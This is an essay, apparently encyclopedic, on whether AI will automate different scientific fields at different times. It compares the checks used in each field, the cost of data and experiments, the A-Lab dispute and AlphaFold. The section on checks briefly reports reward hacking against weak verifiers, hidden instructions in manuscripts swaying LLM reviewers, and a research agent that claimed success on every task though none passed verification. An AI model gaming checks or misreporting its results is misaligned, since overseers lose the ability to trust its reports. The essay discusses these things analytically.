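# Differences between scientific fields and the idea of a single date for automated science

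## What it means to say that AI will automate science

Automated science is scientific research that artificial intelligence (AI) carries out with little or no human labour. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a survey of the subject, defines AI scientists as "machines capable of automating science" and lists the work involved: forming hypotheses, deducing what follows from them, designing and running experiments, interpreting the results and revising beliefs to fit. The machine Adam was the first to make new discoveries by repeating that cycle with physical experiments. Some researchers in the area have adopted the Nobel Turing Challenge, the goal of having AI capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050.

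That goal is one example of a science-automation milestone, a forecast target that AI reaches once it can do the work of science, either entirely or to a stated degree. Forecasters assign a year to such a milestone, or a probability to each year, and use that forecast to reason about what happens to everything else. A single year may not describe all of science, which includes both proving a theorem and running a trial that follows heart patients for five years.

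### Why forecasters picked science

The focus on automating science, rather than driving or legal work, comes mostly from the economics of growth. In his talk *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), the Stanford economist Chad Jones argues that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, while a single new idea can raise the productivity of all of them. Living standards therefore depend on the total stock of ideas. Because people produce ideas, that stock depends on how many people are searching for them. Long-run growth in income per person therefore depends on growth in the number of searchers, and ultimately on population growth.

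AI could change the last link. If software can search for ideas, the number of searchers no longer depends on births. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote both of the definitions below, describes the same limit as a scarcity of human minds. His 2021 essay *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* sets out a loop that could get past this limit, in which AI systems have ideas, including ideas for making more and better AI systems, which then have further ideas. People aren't necessary to the loop, so slow population growth would not limit it. By this reasoning, an AI that could do research would matter more than one that could do any other single job, because its output would include improvements to all the other jobs.

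### Two definitions

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used the term "transformative AI" for the kind of AI that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted to prepare for. He defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under one of several criteria in a more detailed definition, AI qualifies if it is "capable of fulfilling all the necessary functions of human scientists", with no human help, in developing "another technology (or set of technologies)" that people eventually credit as the main cause of such a transition. Karnofsky gave transformative AI, by any of the criteria, at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

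This wording requires the AI to perform *all* the functions of a scientist, from reading the literature to designing the experiment, but only for the development of one sufficiently important technology. Elsewhere in the same post, Karnofsky wrote of contributions "in one field or many", and counted AI that speeds up a few crucial areas of science while remaining limited in others. An AI that could do everything needed to perfect fusion power, but nothing in ecology, might therefore qualify.

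Karnofsky's definition requires only that AI be "capable" of working unaided. He noted that such AI might not work alone, because human scientists working with it could make even faster progress. He included the unaided case to distinguish future systems clearly from those of 2016.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood how large a transition it meant, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative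 AI*, credited Karnofsky with a concrete comparison but thought it far from obvious what would count as meeting it. The transition would also be hard to date, because historians recognize revolutions long afterwards and nobody could confirm in the year itself that AI had met the definition.

Karnofsky's 2021 essay put science at the centre by introducing PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". The name refers to AI that can automate essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology. The definition is no longer restricted to one technology, and it no longer depends on historians' later judgment. PASTA can be a single system or a collection of systems. Karnofsky thought a collection was more likely, with different AIs learning to write papers, criticise designs or judge originality, and "manager" AIs allocating the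 work, until some set of them could do everything in research that used to need a person. He also described PASTA as possibly narrower than artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

The definition of PASTA doesn't specify how much science must speed up. A reader in the forum discussion of Karnofsky's series objected that "speed up" could mean a slight gain on the historical rate or a gain of several orders of magnitude. The reader added that a scientist from an earlier century might say computers had already automated most of science, given how much calculation and illustration they do, and that going from 90% to 99% automation could take years at a familiar pace. Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make progress dramatically faster than ever before, but granted that the series had not tightly proved this. The objection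 holds as a point about wording, since two people could agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree on whether it is PASTA.

### Can do, does do, goes faster

Much of the trouble comes from confusing three claims: that AI *can* do the work of science, that it *does* do this work in real laboratories and departments, and that science *goes faster*. Both of Karnofsky's definitions mix them. He defines PASTA as something that "can" automate whatever is needed to speed up science, and his 2016 definition combines an ability with a historic effect.

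AI may become able to do research on its own without anyone noticing, well before it is used that way. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, made this point in 2026 in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Her scale is based on what would happen to a sector's output if all the humans left. Today, output would fall to nothing in every major sector; tractors, for example, do not farm by themselves. AI reaches *adequacy* when it can first produce some output alone, however little. It reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the humans, and *supremacy* when output would rise without the humans, as it already does in chess, where a person adds nothing to a strong program. People are unlikely to hand research over to barely adequate AI, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone testing for it.

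The scale applies to each sector separately, which suggests many dates instead of one. The date for each sector also depends on which point on the scale is chosen. Cotra sets the threshold for "full automation" of AI research at the point where the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress, a figure that Cotra calls arbitrary. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast.

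Even within one field, whether a milestone has been met can depend on a single word. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting group, gave only a 43% probability that a related milestone had been met, largely because the milestone required a system that its makers described as "autonomous".

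Economic history gives some reason to doubt that using AI in science will make science progress faster. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Many of those inventions automated part of the work of producing ideas, as Jones observes in a passage quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), yet none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. One explanation is that ideas keep getting harder to find, so each great invention only stopped growth from slowing. Another, from *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), is that research has weak links. A desktop computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

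This history covers partial automation, and PASTA is by definition close to complete, so the history is not conclusive evidence of what PASTA would do. Jones thinks a real acceleration is distinctly possible once the great majority of the weak links are gone. Economists' models differ on how much the remaining weak links matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) briefly reviews these models and contrasts two of them. In Aghion and colleagues (2017), the sectors that are hard to improve keep growth bounded, while in Davidson and colleagues (2026), growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough.

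Science can speed up without being fully automated. Scientists with good AI tools could double their output while still doing some of the work themselves.

### What the work is like in different fields

In a *formal field*, such as mathematics or theoretical computer science, proof or calculation settles a claim. In an *empirical field*, somebody has to measure the world by experiment or observation. Some empirical work is *observational science*, where researchers cannot set the conditions they study and have to use what happens, as astronomers do with exploding stars. Every field needs some *check*, a way to decide whether a claim is right that doesn't depend on who or what proposed it.

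A mathematician takes a conjecture, works through special cases and tries to prove it from known results. Other mathematicians then check the proof, or a proof assistant (software such as Lean) checks every step mechanically.

A software researcher with an idea for a faster way to search a database writes the program, runs it and existing programs on the same data, and compares the timings. The answer may come within an hour, and a bad idea wastes little besides computing time.

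To make a new molecule, a chemist plans a series of reactions, runs them, purifies the product and uses instruments to identify it. Each attempt takes hours or days, uses up materials and can fail for reasons the chemist didn't plan for, such as a trace of water in a solvent.

An ecologist studying how the return of wolves affects the plants in a valley may count wolves and plants at the same sites every summer for a decade or more. Nobody can repeat those years in the same valley without the wolves, and a drought halfway through may have effects on the plants that look just like the effects of the wolves.

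In clinical medicine, a researcher testing a drug to prevent strokes recruits thousands of patients, assigns each at random to the drug or a placebo, and waits for strokes to occur. An ethics committee must approve the trial before it begins, and the trial often takes years.

### The objection, and a first reply

If an AI attempts a million short proofs overnight, a proof assistant can check them by morning, but testing a million proposed stroke drugs in trials would take far longer and could not be done at any price. The objection to a single milestone rests on differences this large between fields in checks, data, cost and waiting time. If these differences govern how soon AI can take over a field, then it will take over different fields at different times, perhaps decades apart, and its success at proving hard theorems is little guide to when it could run a drug trial. A forecaster who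 says that AI will automate science in 2035 would then be naming a year when AI had long since taken over some fields and had barely started on others. More evidence would not improve the forecast, because there would be no single event to predict. The date would depend on whether the forecaster counted science as automated when AI had taken over all fields, most of them or any one.

Doubts about whether science is a single thing are as old as the word "scientist". The Cambridge polymath William Whewell first put the word into print in March 1834, in a review of a book by the science writer Mary Somerville. Nerlich (2016), in *Science communication*, quotes Whewell's complaint that the sciences showed a growing tendency to "separation and dismemberment", so much that people who studied the material world had no collective name. Winston Hive's *Eat, Pray . . . Scientist?* reproduces another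 line from the review: "The mathematician turns away from the chemist, the chemist from the naturalist". The new word was meant to supply the missing name, but many researchers disliked it. According to Baldwin (2014), in *How 'man of science' was dumped in favour of 'scientist'*, the naturalist E. Ray Lankester wanted researchers to be content as anatomists, geologists or mathematicians. In 1924 Richard Gregory, the editor of *Nature*, kept the word out of the journal's own prose because he thought it "too comprehensive" for an age of specialists.

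Gregory lost that argument, and his defeat suggests a reply. Chemists and ecologists cannot do each other's jobs, yet people find it useful to call both of them scientists. More importantly, the student who became a chemist could have become an ecologist, because the same human brain can learn either field. An AI with an equally general ability to learn would not need a separate breakthrough for each field, and unlike a student, it could copy itself and enter all of them at once. Karnofsky describes such a route to PASTA, in which AIs first acquire generic human abilities through a great deal of trial and error and then learn science from textbooks "like a normal human".

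Whether AI will be general in that way is an empirical question, which Karnofsky treated as open in 2016. Many of the people he had talked to assumed that reading papers, spotting good questions and designing experiments would each need its own algorithm. Others expected a few broad methods to cover nearly everything. Karnofsky thought that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either view, but that the recent successes of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, somewhat favoured the view that a few broad methods would be enough.

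Even if the second group is right, the reply applies much better to what AI *can* do than to how fast science progresses. A general AI might become able to do a chemist's work and a cardiologist's in the same year, but the stroke trial would still have to wait for patients to have strokes. Karnofsky wrote in his 2016 post that the open problems in AI did not clearly require decades of trial and error, whereas a project such as growing meat from stem cells faced visible delays from slow experiments and regulation. He gave such meat at most a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, and transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving in the same period.

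## How claims are checked in different fields

A proof assistant checks claims faster than a stroke trial does and, unlike the trial, needs no human judgement. Who or what decides that a claim is right is the difference between fields that matters most for current AI, because developers improve today's systems by having them make huge numbers of attempts and scoring each one. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, notes that physics often relies on mathematical consistency and repeatable experiments, biology on laboratory tests and medicine on clinical trials, and that no single framework can verify claims in all three.

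### A ladder of checks

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks eight kinds of check from strongest to weakest. The survey covers research agents, AI systems that choose their own next action in at least one stage of research. Nearly all recent ones run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT.

| Level | What decides that a claim is right | Where it is typical |
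|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proof assistant | Theorem proving |
| 2 | A test that runs the result, such as a program's output on known cases | Software |
| 3 | A physical measurement or a simulator | Robotic laboratories, physics |
| 4 | A cited source | Reviews of the literature |
| 5 | A substitute score, often from another trained model | Systems that improve against an internal metric |
| 6 | An expert's judgement | People working alongside AI |
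| 7 | Agreement among AI agents, or logs of their work | Teams of agents |
| 8 | The model's own opinion | LLMs that grade research |

The order depends on two criteria. Soundness is whether passing the check guarantees that the claim is true, and resistance to gaming is how hard it is for a system to pass without being right.

An experienced chemist's opinion ranks below a simple software test, even though the chemist understands far more than any test covers, because confident writing can mislead an expert. Hidden instructions in a manuscript can similarly change an LLM's verdict on it. A software test checks whether a program returns the expected output, so the result doesn't depend on how well someone describes the program. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which experts rated research ideas without knowing who had written them, and judged an LLM's ideas more novel than those of human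 specialists. When researchers later carried out such ideas, the high ratings did not hold up.

An expert reader may well be a better check than an automatic test for a journal that receives honest work from a few hundred people. Gaming the check matters more with AI because developers select whatever passes from thousands or millions of attempts.

Of the five fields described earlier, software is the easiest to place on the ladder, at level 2. Mathematics is at level 1 when the proof is in a formal language, but a proof in prose depends on the judgement of the mathematicians who read it. Chemistry is at level 3, because an instrument reading can show whether a reaction made the intended product.

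The survey does not cover ecology. A count of wolves is a measurement, but the claim that wolves changed the plants in a valley also depends on what would have happened without them, which nobody measured. Experts have to judge whether the statistical model behind the claim is reasonable, so the claim belongs closer to level 6.

An appendix to the survey puts clinical medicine at level 3, based on clinical evidence, while the main text groups agents that design trials with the weakest checks. Both placements make sense because the appendix describes medicine after a trial and the main text describes it before one.

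### How developers use a check twice

Developers first use a check as a reward during training. The model receives a theorem and attempts a proof, which the proof assistant accepts or rejects. Training then adjusts the model to make the choices behind accepted attempts more likely. After many rounds, the model produces correct proofs more often.

The second use comes after training. The model writes many candidate proofs of a new theorem, and the developers keep only those that the proof assistant accepts. The DeepSeek-Prover systems, which Ding and colleagues describe, use a proof assistant in both ways. Some other provers also invent conjectures, try to prove them and train on the successes, so the proof assistant's check also helps to supply new problems.

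A weak check spoils both uses. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in a thousand is right, and that a check passes every right candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, the check would pass 100 right ones and 999 wrong ones, whereas a proof assistant would pass only the 100 right ones. Fewer than one in ten of the results the check accepts would be right, even though it rejects 99% of wrong candidates.

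If the same check were used as a reward, it would reinforce wrong attempts about ten times as often as right ones. Training would then make the model more likely to produce the kinds of mistake that pass the check, so the 1% error rate would rise. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, if developers train a paper-writing system against an automated reviewer, the system may learn to produce whatever the reviewer scores highly, such as confident phrasing or a familiar arrangement of sections, without its papers becoming more correct. Ding and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a research agent reported success on all eight of its tasks, though none had passed verification.

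### What a passed check leaves open

Even the strongest check covers less than the claim people care about. Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. If someone formalizes a theorem about whole numbers and accidentally assumes that a number is both even and odd, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a trivial proof. A person still has to read the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof. This division of labour already works on a large scale. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, with Lean versions of many of the proofs.

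Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, tried to extend the method beyond mathematics. They gave two AI agents four small problems, one of which was to estimate how many fish of each species live in a lake. The agents proposed a model and its assumptions, a human researcher approved or rejected them, and Lean checked everything that followed from them. Both agents reached correct answers on all four problems. In the longest case, a 428-line proof about the fish, the researcher had to read 97 lines.

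The approach saves a lot of human checking, but people still have to check the empirical part. Lean works out what follows from given assumptions, whereas scientists mostly argue from observations to a theory. Medvedev and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of data turns such an argument into a proof unless someone first assumes a probability model. Their fish came from a simple simulation. In a real lake, the assumed rate at which surveys detect fish could be wrong, and Lean would still accept the proof. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, add that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, since even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other.

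A software test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include, so a sorting program can pass on a hundred lists and crash on an empty one. Benchmarks for AI research have a similar weakness, because an agent that has seen the answers gets the same score as one that solved the problem. When an AI system finds an equation that predicts new data well, the test confirms the predictions but doesn't show that the equation is the underlying law, because several other equations might predict the same data equally well.

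A measurement can be wrong, or people can misread it. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams announced that he had confirmed a prediction of Einstein's theory of gravity. Both his measurements and his theoretical assumptions were flawed, according to Cornelio and colleagues, and it took decades for better experiments to correct the mistake.

### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, became the best-known case of this kind in automated science. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Researchers choose a target compound that calculations predict to be stable or nearly so. Models trained on published recipes select the starting powders and a temperature. Robots mix and heat the powders, then expose the product to X-rays,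 which scatter in a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compares this pattern with those of candidate compounds, adjusts the match and estimates how much of the product is the target. If the target makes up half or less, the system can try another recipe.

Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* in November 2023 that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 targets in 17 days. The paper's original title had "novel materials" where the current one has "inorganic materials".

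Soon afterwards Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the analysis (Chemistry World, 2024). He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others examined 43 products, including two that the laboratory had made only with human help. They concluded that none of them was new in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

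The original paper classed 36 of the products as full successes, but Leeman and colleagues found errors in the analysis of 35. In 18 cases, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray data too poorly for the fit to count as evidence. Three of the compounds were already in the standard database of known crystals.

The most common error, in 24 cases, was treating a disordered compound as an ordered one. In an ordered crystal each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one two elements, such as magnesium and nickel, share the same positions at random. The calculations behind the target list cannot represent shared positions, so they treat every compound as ordered. A disordered compound that chemists had known for decades could therefore appear on the list as a new, ordered one.

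The ordered and disordered versions of a compound can have almost the same X-ray pattern. Five of the products were very likely disordered compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s. In three of the five, the relevant elements scatter X-rays so similarly that this measurement could hardly have revealed an ordered arrangement.

Leeman and colleagues worked from the A-Lab's own published X-ray patterns, so they disputed the interpretation much more than the measurements. They also thought the laboratory's method was aimed too much at confirming the expected structure. To show that a new compound has formed, a chemist must rule out known compounds that might produce the same pattern, including mixtures of them and leftover starting powders. A good fit to the expected structure isn't enough, because different structures can produce identical patterns.

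Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the results. He agreed a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 36 successes out of 57 targets.

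The correction doesn't fully reconcile the two accounts, partly because they define success differently. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. Making a known disordered compound can therefore count as a success, while Leeman and colleagues see the same product as a reason to think that the A-Lab discovered nothing. More X-ray data might show which version the robots made, but would not settle whether it should count as a success.

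The A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, though people still have to verify and interpret its results. If its software misread a whole class of materials, the errors would accumulate correspondingly faster.

### Predicting a trial that nobody has run

Unlike the A-Lab, which had measurements but misread them, an AI agent that designs a clinical trial has no measurements when it makes its prediction. Suppose it predicts that a drug will prevent a fifth of the strokes in a certain group of patients. No calculation can show whether the prediction is right. Researchers have to run the trial and compare patients who took the drug with patients who took a placebo.

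Developers of such agents instead try to make the reasoning easy to inspect. An agent might list the patient characteristics behind its prediction, or link each conclusion to a published study. Readers can then confirm that the evidence exists and that the argument is coherent, but not that the conclusion is true. Ding and colleagues give the example of a system for reading chest X-rays, which can point to a real shadow on the lung and still give the wrong diagnosis.

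Developers could also test an agent on finished trials whose results it has never seen. BioDisco's developers run a similar test on their system, which proposes biomedical hypotheses, by comparing its proposals with papers it could not have read. Ding and colleagues consider this the strongest check available for that kind of work. A good record on past trials would be a reason to trust an agent somewhat more. But those trials all tested drugs that somebody had already thought worth testing, and the next drug may work in a way that none of them did.

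Medicine's randomized trials are among the better checks in empirical science, because random assignment makes it hard to explain away a large difference between the groups. But a trial's result comes years after the prediction, and until then an AI developer cannot use it as a training reward or to filter candidate drugs.

### An audit of research agents

Ding and colleagues also examined which checks existing research agents use. They searched for work published between 2023 and June 2026 and added a few older systems for comparison. They read and coded 26 of the 125 candidates in full, and 24 of those were systems that could run. Nineteen of the 24 did research in AI and machine learning, and five in chemistry or materials. Ding and colleagues concentrated on computing because outsiders can inspect the code and, in principle, run it again.

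Twenty of the 24 systems had public code, but only nine came with the random seeds or activity logs another researcher would need to reproduce a run. Only nine had a method for checking whether a result was new, and the survey found no independent evidence that any of these methods was reliable.

Nine systems worked in a closed loop, meaning that each result helped determine the next step. Ding and colleagues asked whether an outside check, such as a measurement or an independent checker, decided how these systems revised their hypotheses. Seven instead relied on a benchmark score, an internal metric or an automated reviewer. The developers of an eighth claimed to have a closed loop but released nothing to show how it worked.

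Only CAMEO, a materials system from 2020, had an externally validated check inside its loop, because physical measurements determined which experiment it ran next. CAMEO predates LLM agents, so none of the LLM systems in the audit had such a check. ChatBattery, an LLM system that designs battery materials, came close, but its developers used the laboratory only to confirm a final candidate. CAMEO's developers released no code, so in this sample openness was a poor guide to whether a system's claims had been checked externally.

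One person did the main classification of the systems. A second person classified ten of them from their abstracts alone, and agreed with the first 90% of the time on what the developers had released, 60% on novelty checks and 50% on how autonomous the systems were. The figures on released code are therefore the most reliable.

The finding about closed loops also depends on a strict rule and on the choice of sample. Several of the seven failing systems relied on benchmark scores, and the same survey puts tests that run a result at level 2 of its ladder. The sample left out theorem provers, although many of them have a proof assistant inside the loop.

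At least one other LLM system seems to meet the standard. In early 2026, OpenAI connected an agent to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory. According to Scientific American, the system tested more than 36,000 reactions over several rounds and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. The audit is therefore better evidence that few research agents had external checks than that no LLM system did.

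### How much checking explains

The ladder ranks checks on individual claims, but a single system usually makes several kinds of claim, so AI won't necessarily take over whole fields in the ladder's order, with mathematics first, then software, then chemistry. An AI agent that runs telescopes decides where to point them, and the next observation can show whether that was a good decision. The same agent may then infer a star's composition from its light, and nothing in the loop checks that inference. A theorem prover has a level 1 check on its proofs but a much weaker one on its translation of the original problem into Lean. Ding and colleagues warn that the well-checked part of such a system's work can make the rest seem more credible than it should.

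A strong check isn't enough to automate a field either. The robot scientist Adam could check its ideas with physical experiments, but it worked on yeast and would have needed a redesign to move to another science. Some system also has to produce a good idea before a check can identify it. Andrew Beam is the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, a start-up building AI for scientific reasoning. He argues that most Nobel-level discoveries have depended more on intelligence than on the number of experiments. He has a commercial interest in that view, but it fits Adam's history.

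Not every improvement in training comes from the check. Cornelio and colleagues cite work in which LLMs improved on benchmarks even when the rewards were random or when training penalised correct answers. The size of the gains depended on the starting model, which suggests that training sometimes brings out an ability the model already had. If so, some abilities may carry over to fields where the checks are poor.

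Still, the quality of checks probably explains much of why AI progresses faster on some kinds of work than on others, often within the same field. A chemistry system can run a reaction and an instrument can confirm the product, but that measurement doesn't test the system's explanation of why the reaction worked. AI could therefore become reliable at making molecules well before it becomes reliable at explaining how they form. A forecaster predicting a date for automated chemistry would have to decide which of the two to count.

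## Data and the cost of experiments

Even in a field with a good way to check results, each check costs money. If earlier experiments have produced enough data to predict how the next one will turn out, an AI system can rule out some wrong guesses without paying to test them. What AI can do in a field therefore depends on how much data the field has and what it costs to get more.

### The cost of one confirmed finding

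Suppose researchers produce candidates, such as molecules or hypotheses, and test them until one succeeds. Let *g* be the cost of producing a candidate, *t* the cost of testing it, and *p* the share of candidates that succeed. On average, the researchers need 1/*p* candidates for each success and pay *g* + *t* for every one of them, so a confirmed finding costs

(*g* + *t*) / *p*.

The table works through two cases with invented figures.

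| | Chemistry | Drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing a candidate (*g*) | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Cost of testing it (*t*) | $500 | $50 million |
| Share that succeed (*p*) | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Cost of one confirmed finding | $30,000 | $600 million |
| The same, if ideas become free | $10,000 | $500 million |
| The same, if *p* also doubles | $5,000 | $250 million |

If ideas were free, the chemist's cost would fall by two thirds but the drug developer's by only a sixth. Cheaper ideas can't save more than the share of spending that goes on ideas, which is *g* / (*g* + *t*). Doubling the success rate, *p*, halves the cost in both cases because researchers pay for half as many attempts per success. Even if every attempt succeeded, each success would still require one test, which costs $500 for the chemist and $50 million for the drug developer.

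Many free ideas would go untested, because a test is worth paying for only if *p* times the value of a success is greater than *t*. In the drug case, a success would have to be worth more than $500 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, similarly says that scientists are unlikely to pay to test AI-generated hypotheses without a good reason to expect results.

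The formula assumes that the test is always right and that failures have no value, although a recorded failure can help researchers choose better candidates next time. It also treats *g* and *p* as separate. If candidates cost nothing to generate, a developer can produce a thousand for each one tested and have a model pick the most promising. This raises *p*, but only if the model can tell good candidates from bad ones before the test.

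AI can lower *t* as well. In an experiment described in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files for a chemical sample. Within 23 minutes, the model identified the main features of the data and measured the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with a contract laboratory's measurement of 96.33%. The laboratory's finished report took four days, but most of that time was probably waiting, since its records show only about two minutes of hands-on work for one of the two kinds of measurement.

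Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects a much larger fall. He predicts that robots will handle mice and slice tissue around the clock, so that laboratories can run experiments that now take too long and cost too much. If ideas are already free, halving *t* saves exactly as much as doubling *p*. But laboratory robots would do little to reduce the cost of a drug trial, which includes patients, doctors and years of follow-up. In fields that depend on such trials, AI can help mainly by raising *p*.

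### Does AI raise the success rate?

Some of the best evidence that it does comes from protein design. In the main experiment in its August 2026 report, Anthropic asked two Claude models to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work this way. The models chose where on each target the binders should attach, ran specialist design software, and selected the designs that seemed most likely to work. After the initial instructions, people gave them no scientific guidance. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins.

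Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, and the models succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. The success rate was 22.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 26.7% for Claude Mythos Preview when each worked on all its targets at once. Mythos Preview's rate rose to 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Anthropic gives 10–15% as typical for such projects. A laboratory would need to test about four designs for each one that attaches, instead of seven to ten.

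The comparison is not exact, because the typical rate comes from a public database of other people's projects, which had different targets. Many of Anthropic's targets were standard benchmarks that researchers had already studied extensively. Results also varied a lot between targets. On one that Adaptyv Bio had used in a competition, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked in single-target mode, compared with 3.7% of the competitors' designs. On another, a smooth bacterial protein with little to hold on to, none of the models' 90 designs was confirmed to work.

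Even so, a gain this large probably reflects a real improvement in choosing candidates. Adaptyv Bio concluded that Claude is at least as good as an expert at running protein design tools, but added that AI cannot yet solve all diseases.

The improvement is also in an early and relatively cheap test. A successful binder is only a candidate for the next stage of drug development, so a higher success rate in the laboratory lowers *g* for the eventual trial. In the invented drug case, it would reduce the $10 million spent producing a candidate. It would reduce the number of failed trials only if the better binders were also more likely to help patients, which the experiment did not test.

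Albergotti writes that a generation of drugs found through brute-force analysis of large datasets is about to reach the market. A higher success rate for these drugs in trials would be more direct evidence, but he doesn't report one.

### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

Claude's designs relied on specialist models trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. The archive also made possible AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that is probably the best-known success of AI in science. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the protein designer David Baker.

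A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape is slow and expensive. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

To learn how to do this, it needed many proteins whose shapes researchers had already measured. They have been depositing these structures in the Protein Data Bank since 1971. According to *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, a history of the archive, it held 10,000 structures by 1999 and 100,000 by 2014, and it now has more than 230,000. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, from the archive's American branch, estimates that replacing the contents would cost over $20 billion, at an average of $100,000 per structure.

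The archive is also unusually uniform. Each entry records the positions of a molecule's atoms in a standard form, so developers can train a model on structures from thousands of laboratories without first working out how to interpret each laboratory's records. Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, said public data were "essential to the development of AlphaFold", as quoted by the life-science network BioRN.

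AlphaFold 2 also used a much cheaper kind of data, the amino acid sequences of related proteins from different species. These proteins have similar shapes but slightly different sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often accompanies a change in the other, so comparing many related proteins gives clues about which parts are close together. The Decoder's *OpenProteinSet provides open source training data for structural biology at scale* describes these comparisons as the basis for AlphaFold 2's near-experimental accuracy.

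Protein researchers also had a trustworthy way to measure progress. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP give teams only the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published, so no team can train on the answers. The organisers then compare each predicted structure with the measured one. NVIDIA's *The Protein Data Bank (PDB)* calls CASP the gold standard for this kind of test. AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin.

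DeepMind later predicted more than 200 million structures. Measuring that many at $100,000 each would cost $20 trillion, about a thousand times the replacement cost of the archive. But the predictions do not replace measurements for every purpose. Codon's *AI for Science*, an essay from about early 2023, reported that the predicted structures were no better than chance for modelling how proteins interact with molecules such as antibiotics. Later systems, including AlphaFold 3, can predict many such interactions.

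AlphaFold is good evidence that AI can make an expensive measurement almost free once a field has the right data. It is weaker evidence about how soon this will happen elsewhere, because the data took half a century to collect and most of the work came before the AI. Another field might need less time, since governments could pay for a similar archive and robots could fill it faster. But $20 billion is a lot to spend on one type of data, and somebody would first have to decide which measurement was worth making hundreds of thousands of times.

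### Missing reactions and missing species

Chemists have plenty of some kinds of data. OMol25, a dataset released in 2025, contains more than 100 million calculations of molecular properties, covering 83 elements. But calculations don't record what happens when somebody mixes the chemicals. They can also mislead, as they did when the A-Lab's target list showed disordered compounds as ordered.

Records of real reactions come largely from papers and patents, where chemists mostly describe what worked. These records contain too few failures for a model trained on them to learn when a reaction won't work. This bias is hard to measure in chemistry because the missing experiments were never reported, but researchers have measured a similar one in social science. Codon cites a 2014 Stanford study of 221 survey experiments, in which 62% of those with strong results appeared in journals, compared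 with 20% of those with null results.

Suppose chemists published at the same rates and 20 of every 100 attempted reactions worked. About 12 successes and 16 failures would reach the journals. A model trained on the journals would learn from data in which 44% of reactions succeeded, more than twice the true rate, and a developer who relied on it would badly underestimate the cost of a finding.

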